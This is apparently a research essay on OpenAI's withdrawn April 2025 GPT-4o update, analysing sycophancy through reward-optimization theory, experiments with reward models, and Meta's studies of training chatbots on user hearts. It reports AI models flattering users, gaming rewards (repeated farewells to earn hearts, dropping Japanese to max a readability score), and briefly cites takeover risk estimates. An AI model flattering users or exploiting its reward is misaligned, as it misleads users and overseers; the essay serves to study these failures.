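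Christiano repeated the warning days later in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), where he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks ordinary repairs, such as fixing reward hacks and building better graders, will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His warning is therefore a poor guide to whether ordinary repairs would have been enough in April 2025.

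### A weighting and testing error

OpenAI's second post on the update reads like an engineer's incident report, covering what changed, how the checks missed it and what the company will do differently. Others also treated the episode as an engineering failure. Willison (2025) refers to "the sycophancy bug", and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames "lapses in quality control during the alignment process". According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, OpenAI said in private conversations, as it had in public, that the increase in sycophancy was a mistake, caused at least partly by overreacting to user feedback.

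The error reading can use most of the facts that the persistence reading uses.

1. Before the April update, OpenAI's primary reward signal was holding sycophancy in check.
2. The update combined several changes that weakened this signal. The weights of the rewards are settings, which OpenAI chose and can change.
3. The fault reached the public because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted its A/B results over its expert testers. It can change both of these practices.
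4. OpenAI recognised the problem within days, went back to the earlier version and announced changes to its launch process.

The episode resulted from mistakes in how OpenAI weighted reward signals and tested the model. Ordinary fixes can correct these mistakes, and the episode does not show that reward exploitation is out of control.

This argument explains the timing. OpenAI had been training GPT-4o with reinforcement learning since before its launch in May 2024. If such training inevitably led to gross flattery, earlier updates should have caused a similar outcry. Something specific seems to have changed in April, and OpenAI can suggest what it might have been.

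This reading also suggests fixes that don't require a scientific advance. In its second post, OpenAI committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It was also adding sycophancy to the tests a model must undergo before release, and in some cases it planned to let volunteers try a new model early and give feedback.

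Premise 3 is slightly generous to OpenAI, given the evidence that staff had already discussed the sycophancy on Slack. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. But a company can correct bad judgement as well as missing tests, so the argument still holds if premise 3 is revised.

The error reading depends most on premise 1. If the primary reward signal had kept sycophancy at an acceptable level, OpenAI could repair the fault by restoring the old balance. Otherwise, that would bring back a model that was already too flattering. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates and the evidence on GG, the version that OpenAI restored, both suggest that the model was already too flattering. *Personality and Persuasion* likewise describes GPT-4o's growing sycophancy as a steady trend that the April update amplified, and found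 a stark contrast with o3, another OpenAI model, even before the update.

A defender could instead adopt the weaker premise that the primary reward signal had kept sycophancy low enough to avoid a public outcry. This may well be true, but avoiding an outcry is a low standard for a behaviour that many people enjoy.

The speed of the rollback is also weak evidence that reward exploitation is under control. OpenAI could go back to GG because it had kept a copy. That is good practice and limits the damage from a bad model, but it doesn't show that the company knows how to train a better one. Correcting the problem would take a later model that learns from user feedback without learning to flatter.

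Lambert belongs in this camp as well as the other. In the same post where he says RLHF "will never fully be solved", he complains that too many people blame malice for "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". The two statements are compatible, since a software company can fix any particular bug and still expect to find new ones, and Lambert seems to regard RLHF in much the same way. He points out that one default model has to suit a huge variety of users, and that a better personality helps with everyday tasks such as coding but is extremely hard to separate from whatever draws some users into an engagement trap. Developers will therefore keep making errors of this kind, even if they fix each one.

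That position does not necessarily contradict the optimists' claim, which allows for some exploitation in every model. If the failures stay rare, brief and fixable, developers can reasonably describe the problem as under control. To refute the claim, someone who believes exploitation persists has to show that failures are frequent, severe or hard to notice. Adler's suspicion that training could teach a model to conceal its flattery is an argument that failures could be hard to notice, and it is a stronger challenge to the claim than the observation that RLHF remains imperfect.

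### The reward was satisfied, not exploited

Lambert's remark about malice was a reply to the surprising number of people he knew in the AI world who thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and had retreated only because of the backlash. The target reading is a more careful version of their suspicion, because it does not require anyone at OpenAI to have ordered the flattery.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that constant praise from a language model is a dark pattern, a design that tricks users into doing something they would rather not do. A subscription that is easy to start but takes a phone call to cancel is another example. Goedecke includes praise because it leads people to spend more time talking to the model. Misplaced praise can also bring people back, as when someone publishes work their chatbot called brilliant,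 meets with indifference, and returns to the chatbot for comfort.

Goedecke thinks the backlash had little to do with a dislike of sycophancy. He says GPT-4o "isn't good at being sycophantic", at least to the jaded engineers who complained, and the average user may have loved it. Developers also compete in public rankings where anonymous users vote for the response they like better, which pushes them all toward sycophancy. When readers objected that a dark pattern has to be intentional, he added to his post that a broken "unsubscribe" button traps the customer whether or not anyone meant it to. He also believes that sycophancy is "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention".

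Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at OpenAI's commercial position. By his figures, the company had at least 800 million weekly users, so keeping them mattered more than reaching new ones. He suspects that Altman saw the update as a failure "of execution" and not of principle, and that OpenAI therefore wanted to make the flattery less blatant rather than remove it. He suggests that most people accept flattery if it looks enough like honesty. Romero concedes that the system prompt shows no sign of intent, and he concludes that the result was partly intentional and partly not.

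These writers were inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later supplied evidence from inside it, which makes the argument much stronger.

1. Users liked the update. In A/B tests they preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.
2. OpenAI wanted users to like ChatGPT and come back to it.
3. Training and selection therefore gave the company what it was trying to get.
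4. What people like and return to can still be bad for them.

Therefore, the fault lay in what OpenAI chose to maximize, and a more accurate reward model would have produced the same flattery or more.

There is decent evidence for premise 1. Four employees described the A/B tests, and Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed with concern at the time that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy". But HH also contained changes to memory, science and coding, any of which could have made people prefer it, so a comparison between two whole models can't show that users were rewarding the flattery. OpenAI also hasn't published the size of the preference or whether it lasted beyond the test. A silent majority supposedly enjoyed HH, but Goedecke admits that only OpenAI knows how they felt.

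The target reading depends most on premise 2. A company that measures how often people return may value their return for its own sake or as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". If that is right, the return rate is a proxy for usefulness rather than the target itself.

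Other evidence from the same investigation suggests that usage had become a goal in itself. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because colleagues who cared about impressive research did not see why usage mattered. In October 2025, he told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

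The October memo is the clearest document, but it came six months after HH. It shows what OpenAI's managers wanted under heavy competition in the autumn. By then the company had replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model that some users found cold, which it is unlikely to have done if it cared only about being liked.

Lambert's counter-evidence comes from conversations with leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories. He reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar" and that they were busy with more immediate problems, such as getting models to respond sensibly to sensitive requests. But these people do not necessarily decide which model a company releases. In the ChinaTalk interview, Lambert said he did not know whether OpenAI's leaders choose from several candidates, and he left open whether the outcome had been "somewhat intentional". Jordan Schneider,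 who interviewed him, expected companies to give in to commercial pressure eventually. He noted that Altman had just hired an executive whom Schneider credited with building Facebook's A/B testing and its feed, and he argued that if OpenAI held back, another company would not.

Together, these accounts suggest that different parts of OpenAI had different goals. The staff who shaped the model's character had a written standard that ruled out flattery, while the product team tracked how many people came back. The target reading therefore explains how OpenAI chose HH from the candidates more convincingly than how HH became flattering. Applying it to the training stage would require evidence that OpenAI added the click reward to increase usage, and no such evidence is public.

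### Whether "exploitation" is the right word

A model can exploit its reward even when users like its flattering answers, because there are different ways to earn an undeserved reward. Unless we distinguish those ways, calling this exploitation may seem odd, since the reward was supposed to go up when users were pleased, and they were.

Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and the model calls it superb. The reward model might give this answer a high score even though the user would have found it ridiculous and clicked thumbs-down. Everyone would call that misprediction exploitation. Alternatively, the reward model might correctly predict a thumbs-up, because the user enjoys the praise and does not yet know that the plan will fail, while the developer wanted the user to get good advice. Finally, the developer might want only the thumbs-up, in which case the answer is a complete success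 by the developer's standards, however badly things turn out for the user.

Whether a behavior counts as reward exploitation depends on what the developer actually wanted. It counts when the reward model mispredicts users' reactions, and also when an accurate prediction leads to bad advice that the developer did not want. It does not count only if the developer wanted nothing more than a thumbs-up. Users' enjoyment of the responses does not settle the question, because it was never the definition of success.

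Georgetown Law adopts a definition of sycophancy that makes the same point. Under it, sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers. A weakness for praise is such a quirk, so a model can exploit the user who rates its answer, even if that user is delighted with it.

OpenAI's statements about the April update fit the middle case, where the click is real but misleading. The Model Spec had ruled out flattery before the update, and afterwards the company wrote that user feedback was critical but that it was OpenAI's responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly. Feedback would not need interpreting if it were itself the goal. A sceptic can fairly reply that companies often publish fine principles and then pay their managers for growth, which is why premise 2 of the target reading matters so much. But OpenAI withdrew a model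 that had done well on its usage measures, despite some embarrassment, which is hard to explain if usage was the only objective.

So "exploitation" is a reasonable description of HH, though the model may have exploited a real human preference rather than a mistake in the reward model. This matters in practice because new clicks from users can correct a mistaken reward model but not a liking for flattery.

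"Satisfied" is also ambiguous. The clicks and the A/B tests recorded how people felt during or soon after a conversation, and OpenAI promised in its first post to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A person who is delighted by a reply may feel patronised by it a few days later. In that case HH earned a high reward without satisfying the user, and the target reading would have to include a poor measure of satisfaction as well as a poor choice of goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that, in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does mean that a company cannot tell from a rising return rate whether its users are doing well.

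### Four questions that divide the readings

Much of the disagreement so far has been about motives and labels, which evidence rarely settles. Answering four factual questions could do more to decide between the readings.

1. What does a user-feedback signal do under optimization? If training on users' approval produces flattery in many models and at modest weights, the persistence reading gains. If flattery appears only when the signal has too much weight or nothing to counterbalance it, the fault looks more like an error in the settings. The target reading requires something further, that users go on preferring the flattering model as training proceeds.

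2. Why did the checks pass HH? A missing test is easy to add, so if that was the whole problem, the error reading is in good shape. The target reading would lead one to expect checks that measured the same approval that the reward did, and so could only confirm it. The most worrying answer would be that a well-designed test for sycophancy would have passed the model too.

3. Did the correction hold? Later models that used feedback from users and stayed honest with them would be the best evidence for an ordinary, correctable error. If sycophancy kept returning in new forms despite serious efforts to remove it, that would favour persistence. A company that knew how to reduce it and then let it rise again to win back users would fit the target reading better.

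4. Which remedies were in use? The persistence reading is strongest if OpenAI had refreshed its reward model, combined several reward models and used rubric judges that penalised flattery, and the update went wrong anyway. If it had done little of this, an optimist can say that the episode never tested the remedies. The target reading makes the purpose of each remedy important as well as its presence.

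## How an added reward signal can increase sycophancy

According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked beneficial made GPT-4o sycophantic when combined. Shapira and colleagues give a mathematical account of when training a model to maximize a reward makes it more sycophantic. Their account shows how OpenAI's explanation could be true and which other explanations would fit the same facts, but it can't show what happened inside the company.

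### When optimization increases agreement

The theory starts from the formula for the best solution under a drift penalty, with β = 1/λ as the strength of optimization:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses.

Suppose a prompt x contains a false belief, and every response y either agrees with it or corrects it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight e^(βr), which means that the agreeing responses among those the starting model would write tend to have the larger weights. The size of the change is

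change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of its agreeing and correcting responses. The theorem holds for any behaviour that can be scored within fixed limits, so it could also apply to praise for a bad business plan. This matters for GPT-4o, whose most notorious replies were praise and validation.

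The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. Training of this kind only changes the proportions of responses that the model already gives, so it has little effect when nearly all of them are alike. If agreeing responses score 0.2 higher than corrections and β is 5, a model that starts at 50% agreement ends at 73%, while one that starts at 1% ends below 3%.

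Confidence in its own knowledge protects a model from sycophancy only while the reward gap is small, which limits Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a confident model is almost immune. With a gap of 1.0 instead of 0.2, the same training would raise the model's agreement rate from 1% to 60%. Confidence also protects less on questions without a settled answer, such as whether a business plan is good.

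When β is small, the formula reduces to β · p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting, so a developer only has to compare the two averages. Under stronger optimization, comparing averages can be misleading because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest-scoring responses.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect, except that only the ranking of the scores matters. With 16 draws, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely as it would be with a single draw, and a response at the median is almost never selected. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

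### How labellers' choices tilt the reward

In this theory, optimization can amplify a tilt toward agreement in the reward but can't create one, so the tilt must come from the judgements the reward is based on. The relevant comparisons are between an agreeing response and a correcting one. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability q that a labeller prefers the agreeing response, convert it to log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), and average the results. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing responses minus the mean reward for correcting ones.

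A labeller who prefers the agreeing response 55% of the time produces a gap of 0.2. In the example above, that gap raised a model's agreement from 50% to 73%, so a preference that would be hard to notice in the data can have a large effect on the trained model.

However, the share of comparisons that agreement wins isn't enough to show whether its average reward is higher than that of correction. Suppose labellers choose mildly agreeable responses over corrections 60% of the time but choose outrageous ones only 1% of the time, and one agreeing response in ten is outrageous. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average reward is lower because the outrageous responses lose so consistently that they receive a very low reward. Such a reward could appear to restrain flattery while still favouring its milder forms.

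Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the guarantee for that case is weaker. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points in the reward model's predictions is enough to void the guarantee for a tilt of 0.2, although the tilt may still exist.

Labellers may prefer agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or because they hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this. Preference data analysed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives the conjecture mixed support. Chatbot Arena's users, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts. The margin for such claims was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's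 data, where paid workers judged answers as if they had written the requests. But across all claims the margin was slightly larger in Anthropic's data, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Clicks in ChatGPT also come from the person who asked the question, and only from those who choose to click. Frustration is an obvious motive for a thumbs-down, but Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. The theorems about comparisons don't cover single clicks, but the optimization result applies to any reward. If predicted clicks are more favorable for flattering answers than for honest ones, optimizing that prediction alone will make flattery more common.

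### Experiments with public reward models

To find out how often agreeing with the user earns a higher reward, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual quiz questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In another set of prompts, the user challenges the model's previous answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

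Agreeing responses earned a higher average reward than corrective ones on about 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so increasing model size within this range did not remove the problem.

The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

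These results support the proposed mechanism, but they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in ChatGPT. The reward models were small by commercial standards, and all the questions had factual answers. The instructions to support the user may also have produced a warmer or more assertive style, which the reward models could have preferred for its own sake. The researchers did not control for this.

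### Three changes that pass separately and fail together

OpenAI published no reward weights, so the following example is invented. Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and the primary reward signal scores agreement 1.0 lower than correction. The developer considers three changes, each adding 0.4 to the reward for agreement. For simplicity, all agreeing responses get one score and all corrections get another.

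| Changes included | Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | Agreement when β = 5 | Agreement when β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| One | −0.6 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two | −0.2 | 14% | 5% |
| Three | +0.2 | 54% | 76% |

A developer who tested each change separately at β = 5 would measure 2% agreement for each. If the limit for release were 5%, all three would pass, but the combination would far exceed it. Each change multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, which adds only 2 percentage points when agreement is rare but 40 when it is already 14%.

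The last two columns show that stronger optimization, represented by doubling β, makes the model less sycophantic when the total reward favours correction and more sycophantic when it favours sycophancy. A team whose additional training usually makes its model more honest could therefore get the opposite result from the same procedure after a modest change to the rewards.

The example also suggests caution about blaming a single change. Whichever change the developer adds last appears to cause 40 of the 54 points, though it is no worse than the other two. If GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was already too flattering, the April update may have started partway down the table. In that case, removing the click reward could have prevented the outcry even if that reward contributed no more than earlier changes did.

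The changes to memory and fresher data could alter the starting rate of agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. In the example, raising the starting rate from 30% to 37% would increase agreement from 54% to about 61% with all three changes, but only from 0.3% to 0.4% with none of them. A memory effect of that size could worsen an existing problem but would be unlikely to cause one, which fits OpenAI's remark that memory aggravated sycophancy in some cases.

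The claim that the changes "weakened the influence" of the primary reward signal needs a further assumption, because adding a reward that scores agreeing and correcting responses equally would change nothing in this model. The primary signal loses influence only if its share of the total also shrinks, for instance because the developer reduces its weight to make room for the new reward. Halving that weight in the example would raise agreement from 0.3% to 3.4%. But a lower weight alone could never raise agreement above the starting 30%, which would require a reward that favours agreement or a change in the starting model.

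Some training algorithms automatically weaken the influence of existing rewards when a new one is added. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, adds up each one's rewards, and divides each total's difference from the average by the spread of the totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how closely the resulting training signal follows each reward. A reward used alone has a correlation of 1 with the signal. Adding a second reward with the same spread reduces this to 0.71 if the two are unrelated, and to 0.5 if they tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5. OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used for GPT-4o, but the calculation shows how a new reward could weaken an old one's influence without anyone intending it.

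### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They require that training leave the model no more likely to agree with false beliefs than it was at the start. Among all the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief:

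penalty = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

The penalty is zero if training would not increase agreement without it. Otherwise, it is just large enough to cancel the increase. With all three changes in the example, the penalty is 0.2 and lowers agreement from 54% to 30%. That is still far above the developer's rate of 0.3% before any changes, and returning to that rate would take a penalty of 1.2. The penalty only keeps the trained model from being more sycophantic than the starting model, which is a modest standard when the starting model is itself sycophantic.

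A separate penalty for every prompt would require a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all of them. Neither version was used to train a model there, but related work gives some reason for optimism. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activations in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Subtracting the classifier's output from the reward made several open models less sycophantic.

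The penalty depends on software that detects when a response endorses a false belief. This is fairly easy when the user states a wrong fact and much harder when the user only implies the belief, or when the response endorses it by omission. A detector that can't distinguish false beliefs from true ones would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Training would optimize against the detector too, so the model could learn forms of flattery that the detector misses.

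### Three different faults

Lambert describes the April update as partly "bog-standard over-optimization". His textbook notes that people use "over-optimization" both for the measured effect and for the looser observation that too much RLHF makes models worse. Neither meaning specifies what was wrong with the reward, and at least three different faults could produce the same flattering model.

One possible cause is that the rewards are weighted wrongly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this misweighting and gives the example of a traffic system that should reduce both commuting time and acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions. The reward is misweighted if it includes both goals but gives one too little weight. A chatbot's rewards might likewise cover both honesty and pleasantness but give honesty too little weight. The developer can fix this by changing the weights.

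Even a reward that perfectly predicts users' reactions can be biased toward sycophancy, because users like being agreed with. Reducing the reward's weight limits the damage but doesn't remove the bias. If the developer trained on this reward alone, even weak optimization would increase sycophancy, so a small experiment could reveal the bias.

An error that matters only at extreme scores is the hardest to catch. In another invented case, every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% mistakenly score 3. The average reward strongly favours correction. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, training at β = 1 reduces agreement to 16%, so an early test would show improvement. But agreement reaches 64% at β = 3 and 99% at β = 5, because training increasingly favours the few flattering answers that the reward overrates. This resembles the rise and fall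 in the gold-score curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively likely, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, but it warns that future rewards may not be.

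OpenAI's account best fits a wrong mix of reward signals, because OpenAI blames the combined changes for weakening a reward that had restrained sycophancy. Its statement that user feedback can favour agreeable responses also suggests a biased reward. Both faults can occur together, as in the three-change example, where each change favours agreement and the primary signal outweighs any two of the changes but not all three.

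The information OpenAI published doesn't rule out an error at extreme scores. A fall in sycophancy early in training followed by a sharp rise would point to such an error, but the company released no measurements from intermediate versions of the model. Its statement that each change had "looked beneficial individually" doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and one change alone could have made the model much more flattering and still have looked beneficial.

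Which explanation is correct affects how strongly the episode counts against the claim that developers have reward exploitation under control. If the mix was wrong, the episode looks more like an ordinary, correctable error. A biased reward would make people's approval harder to use safely, but a developer could detect the bias in advance. An error that stays hidden until optimization is strong would be the most troubling, because small trials would give false reassurance.

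### Does training always climb the simplest reward?

Lambert claims that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest reward. In the ideal theory, only the total reward determines where training ends, so it makes no difference which reward is simplest. But real training runs stop before that point, so the rewards that the model learns fastest can dominate the result.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of the claim. They trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another, much easier to learn, for staying under a length limit. The training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model show an almost perfect length score after about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness at first declined. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how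 often answers ran too long. The model clearly began to give up some brevity only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

This is good evidence for a weaker version of Lambert's claim, that an easy reward tends to dominate unless its weight is very small. The same researchers worked around the problem by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

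An easy reward can keep distracting a model that has largely learned to satisfy it. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that when reward weights are fixed, a nearly satisfied reward keeps its influence as long as the model's responses still score differently on it. They reduced each reward's weight as its average score approached the maximum. In mathematics, this improved correctness over Liu and colleagues' method in 12 of 15 comparisons, although each result came from a single training run.

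How much a reward varies between responses may matter more than how simple it is. Ichihara and colleagues showed that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. In one experiment, they trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for using easy Japanese. The readability scores varied more, and one model eventually stopped writing Japanese, which earned it an almost perfect readability score. Readable text may also be easier to produce than an accurate translation, so this experiment alone can't show whether variation or simplicity was responsible. Better evidence comes from a simpler simulation that used three rewards based on the same underlying values but with different amounts of random noise. GRPO followed the noisiest one, which was certainly not the easiest to learn from.

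*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for RLHF in general. Training is very slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the model being trained is likely to write, however accurate those scores are. A less accurate reward model can train the model faster if its scores differ more between responses.

The simplest reward does not always dominate. A reward tends to dominate when it is easy to raise, varies widely between the model's current responses and has a large enough weight. OpenAI has not published any of this information about its user-feedback signal. The experiments also used small open models and rewards that a program could compute, and none included a reward for pleasing users. Giving the easy reward only to correct answers would be harder with ChatGPT, because a program can check the answer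 to a mathematics problem but not whether someone's business plan deserves praise.

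## What happened when other models were trained on user approval

OpenAI has not published the effect of its click reward alone, but Meta has published results for a similar one. They are the closest available evidence of what happens when a model is optimized for user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes training a Llama model partly on the hearts that people attach to messages from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. It reports the reward weights, the results of live tests and the side effects.

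### Training on hearts at Meta

Users give a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. The team also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but chose hearts partly because they had the strongest positive correlation with new users staying active into their second week. Return visits therefore influenced the choice of proxy before training began.

Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart from users, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. The messages it scored highly tended to use warm, emotional language, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone or style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team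 relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on judgements by expert annotators. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not directly constrain the answers that the heart model scored. A KL penalty limited drift. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

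| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

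Both versions lost some helpfulness and safety. According to the paper's introduction, the method raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but this overstates the result for the version with the heavier weight, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The farewells are the clearest case of reward exploitation. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model with the heavier weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished them well, and it did so again after each further line. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

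The model seems to have started exploiting the reward at the lower weight, and this became obvious at the higher one. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight because they did not see the model repeat its farewells. But its use of "bye" nearly tripled at that weight, and in one of their sample replies, the model answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you".

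The farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, adding the word to another 2% of messages raises the overall rate by only about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. The team attributes the increase to tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

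The heart model also predicted user behavior well. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, none of them trained directly on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live hearts, and the team also recommends using it to screen releases. Users did like the warmer replies and gave more hearts in the live test, so the chat model's loss of helpfulness by the annotators' standard did not come mainly from the reward model's errors in predicting what users liked.

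This supports the view that GPT-4o exploited a real human preference. But the parallel is incomplete because Han and colleagues report no test of sycophancy, and a model may be cheerful without praising a hopeless business plan.

The results also give some support to the view that OpenAI simply set its rewards badly. Meta's team tried several weights for the reward, found that the damage grew with the weight, and judged a lower weight a healthy balance. But they managed the problem by using less of the reward. They write that "friendliness hacks" put "a hard limit" on how far they can optimize for hearts, and that eliminating the hacking remains an open problem.

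### A failed update to Meta's character chatbots

Another Meta team came to distrust user clicks as a direct training reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users used them). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the one before in week-long A/B tests.

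The exception was version 12. During development, the team recorded how often reward models scored each new version's answers higher than the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. On conversations from ordinary users, version 12 won 70.7%, which looked like an unusually large improvement. But in the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

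The team found the explanation in a second set of comparisons, which used conversations from internal testers. Version 12 won only 43.7% of these against its predecessor. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and that the model had overfitted to the kind of user conversations used to train the reward model. Emoji use also rose sharply, although the rise had begun in version 11, one of their most successful versions.

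They then decided that a new version should win less than 65% of the comparisons, ideally about 60%, and that a large difference between the two sets of conversations would count as a warning. The next three versions stayed below 65% and engagement rose again, with breadth up 8.8% and depth up 11.2% in version 14.

The limit is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence for it. It is based on one failure and a handful of successes. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce the emojis, so the limit may not have caused the recovery.

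Version 12 is a production example of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the proxy score rose while the quality it stood for fell. Its failure differed from that of HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because a live test exposed version 12, while HH did well in OpenAI's A/B tests. A limit on win rates would catch a model over-optimized against its reward model, but not necessarily one that flatters people who enjoy it. None of the response characteristics that Meta's team charted measured sycophancy.

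The main reward for these characters came from trained annotators' preferences. The team had also built models to predict five user reactions, including thumbs-up clicks, hearts and whether the person wrote again within ten minutes. They judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing the failure of version 12 as one reason. They do not say clearly how much the predictions contributed to that failure.

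Their other reasons concern the clicks. People often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it when the final answer arrives, so the reward favours long answers over useful questions. The balance of positive and negative clicks varies between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score the activity instead of the answer. The reward model may also credit the latest reply for the user's good mood earlier in the conversation.

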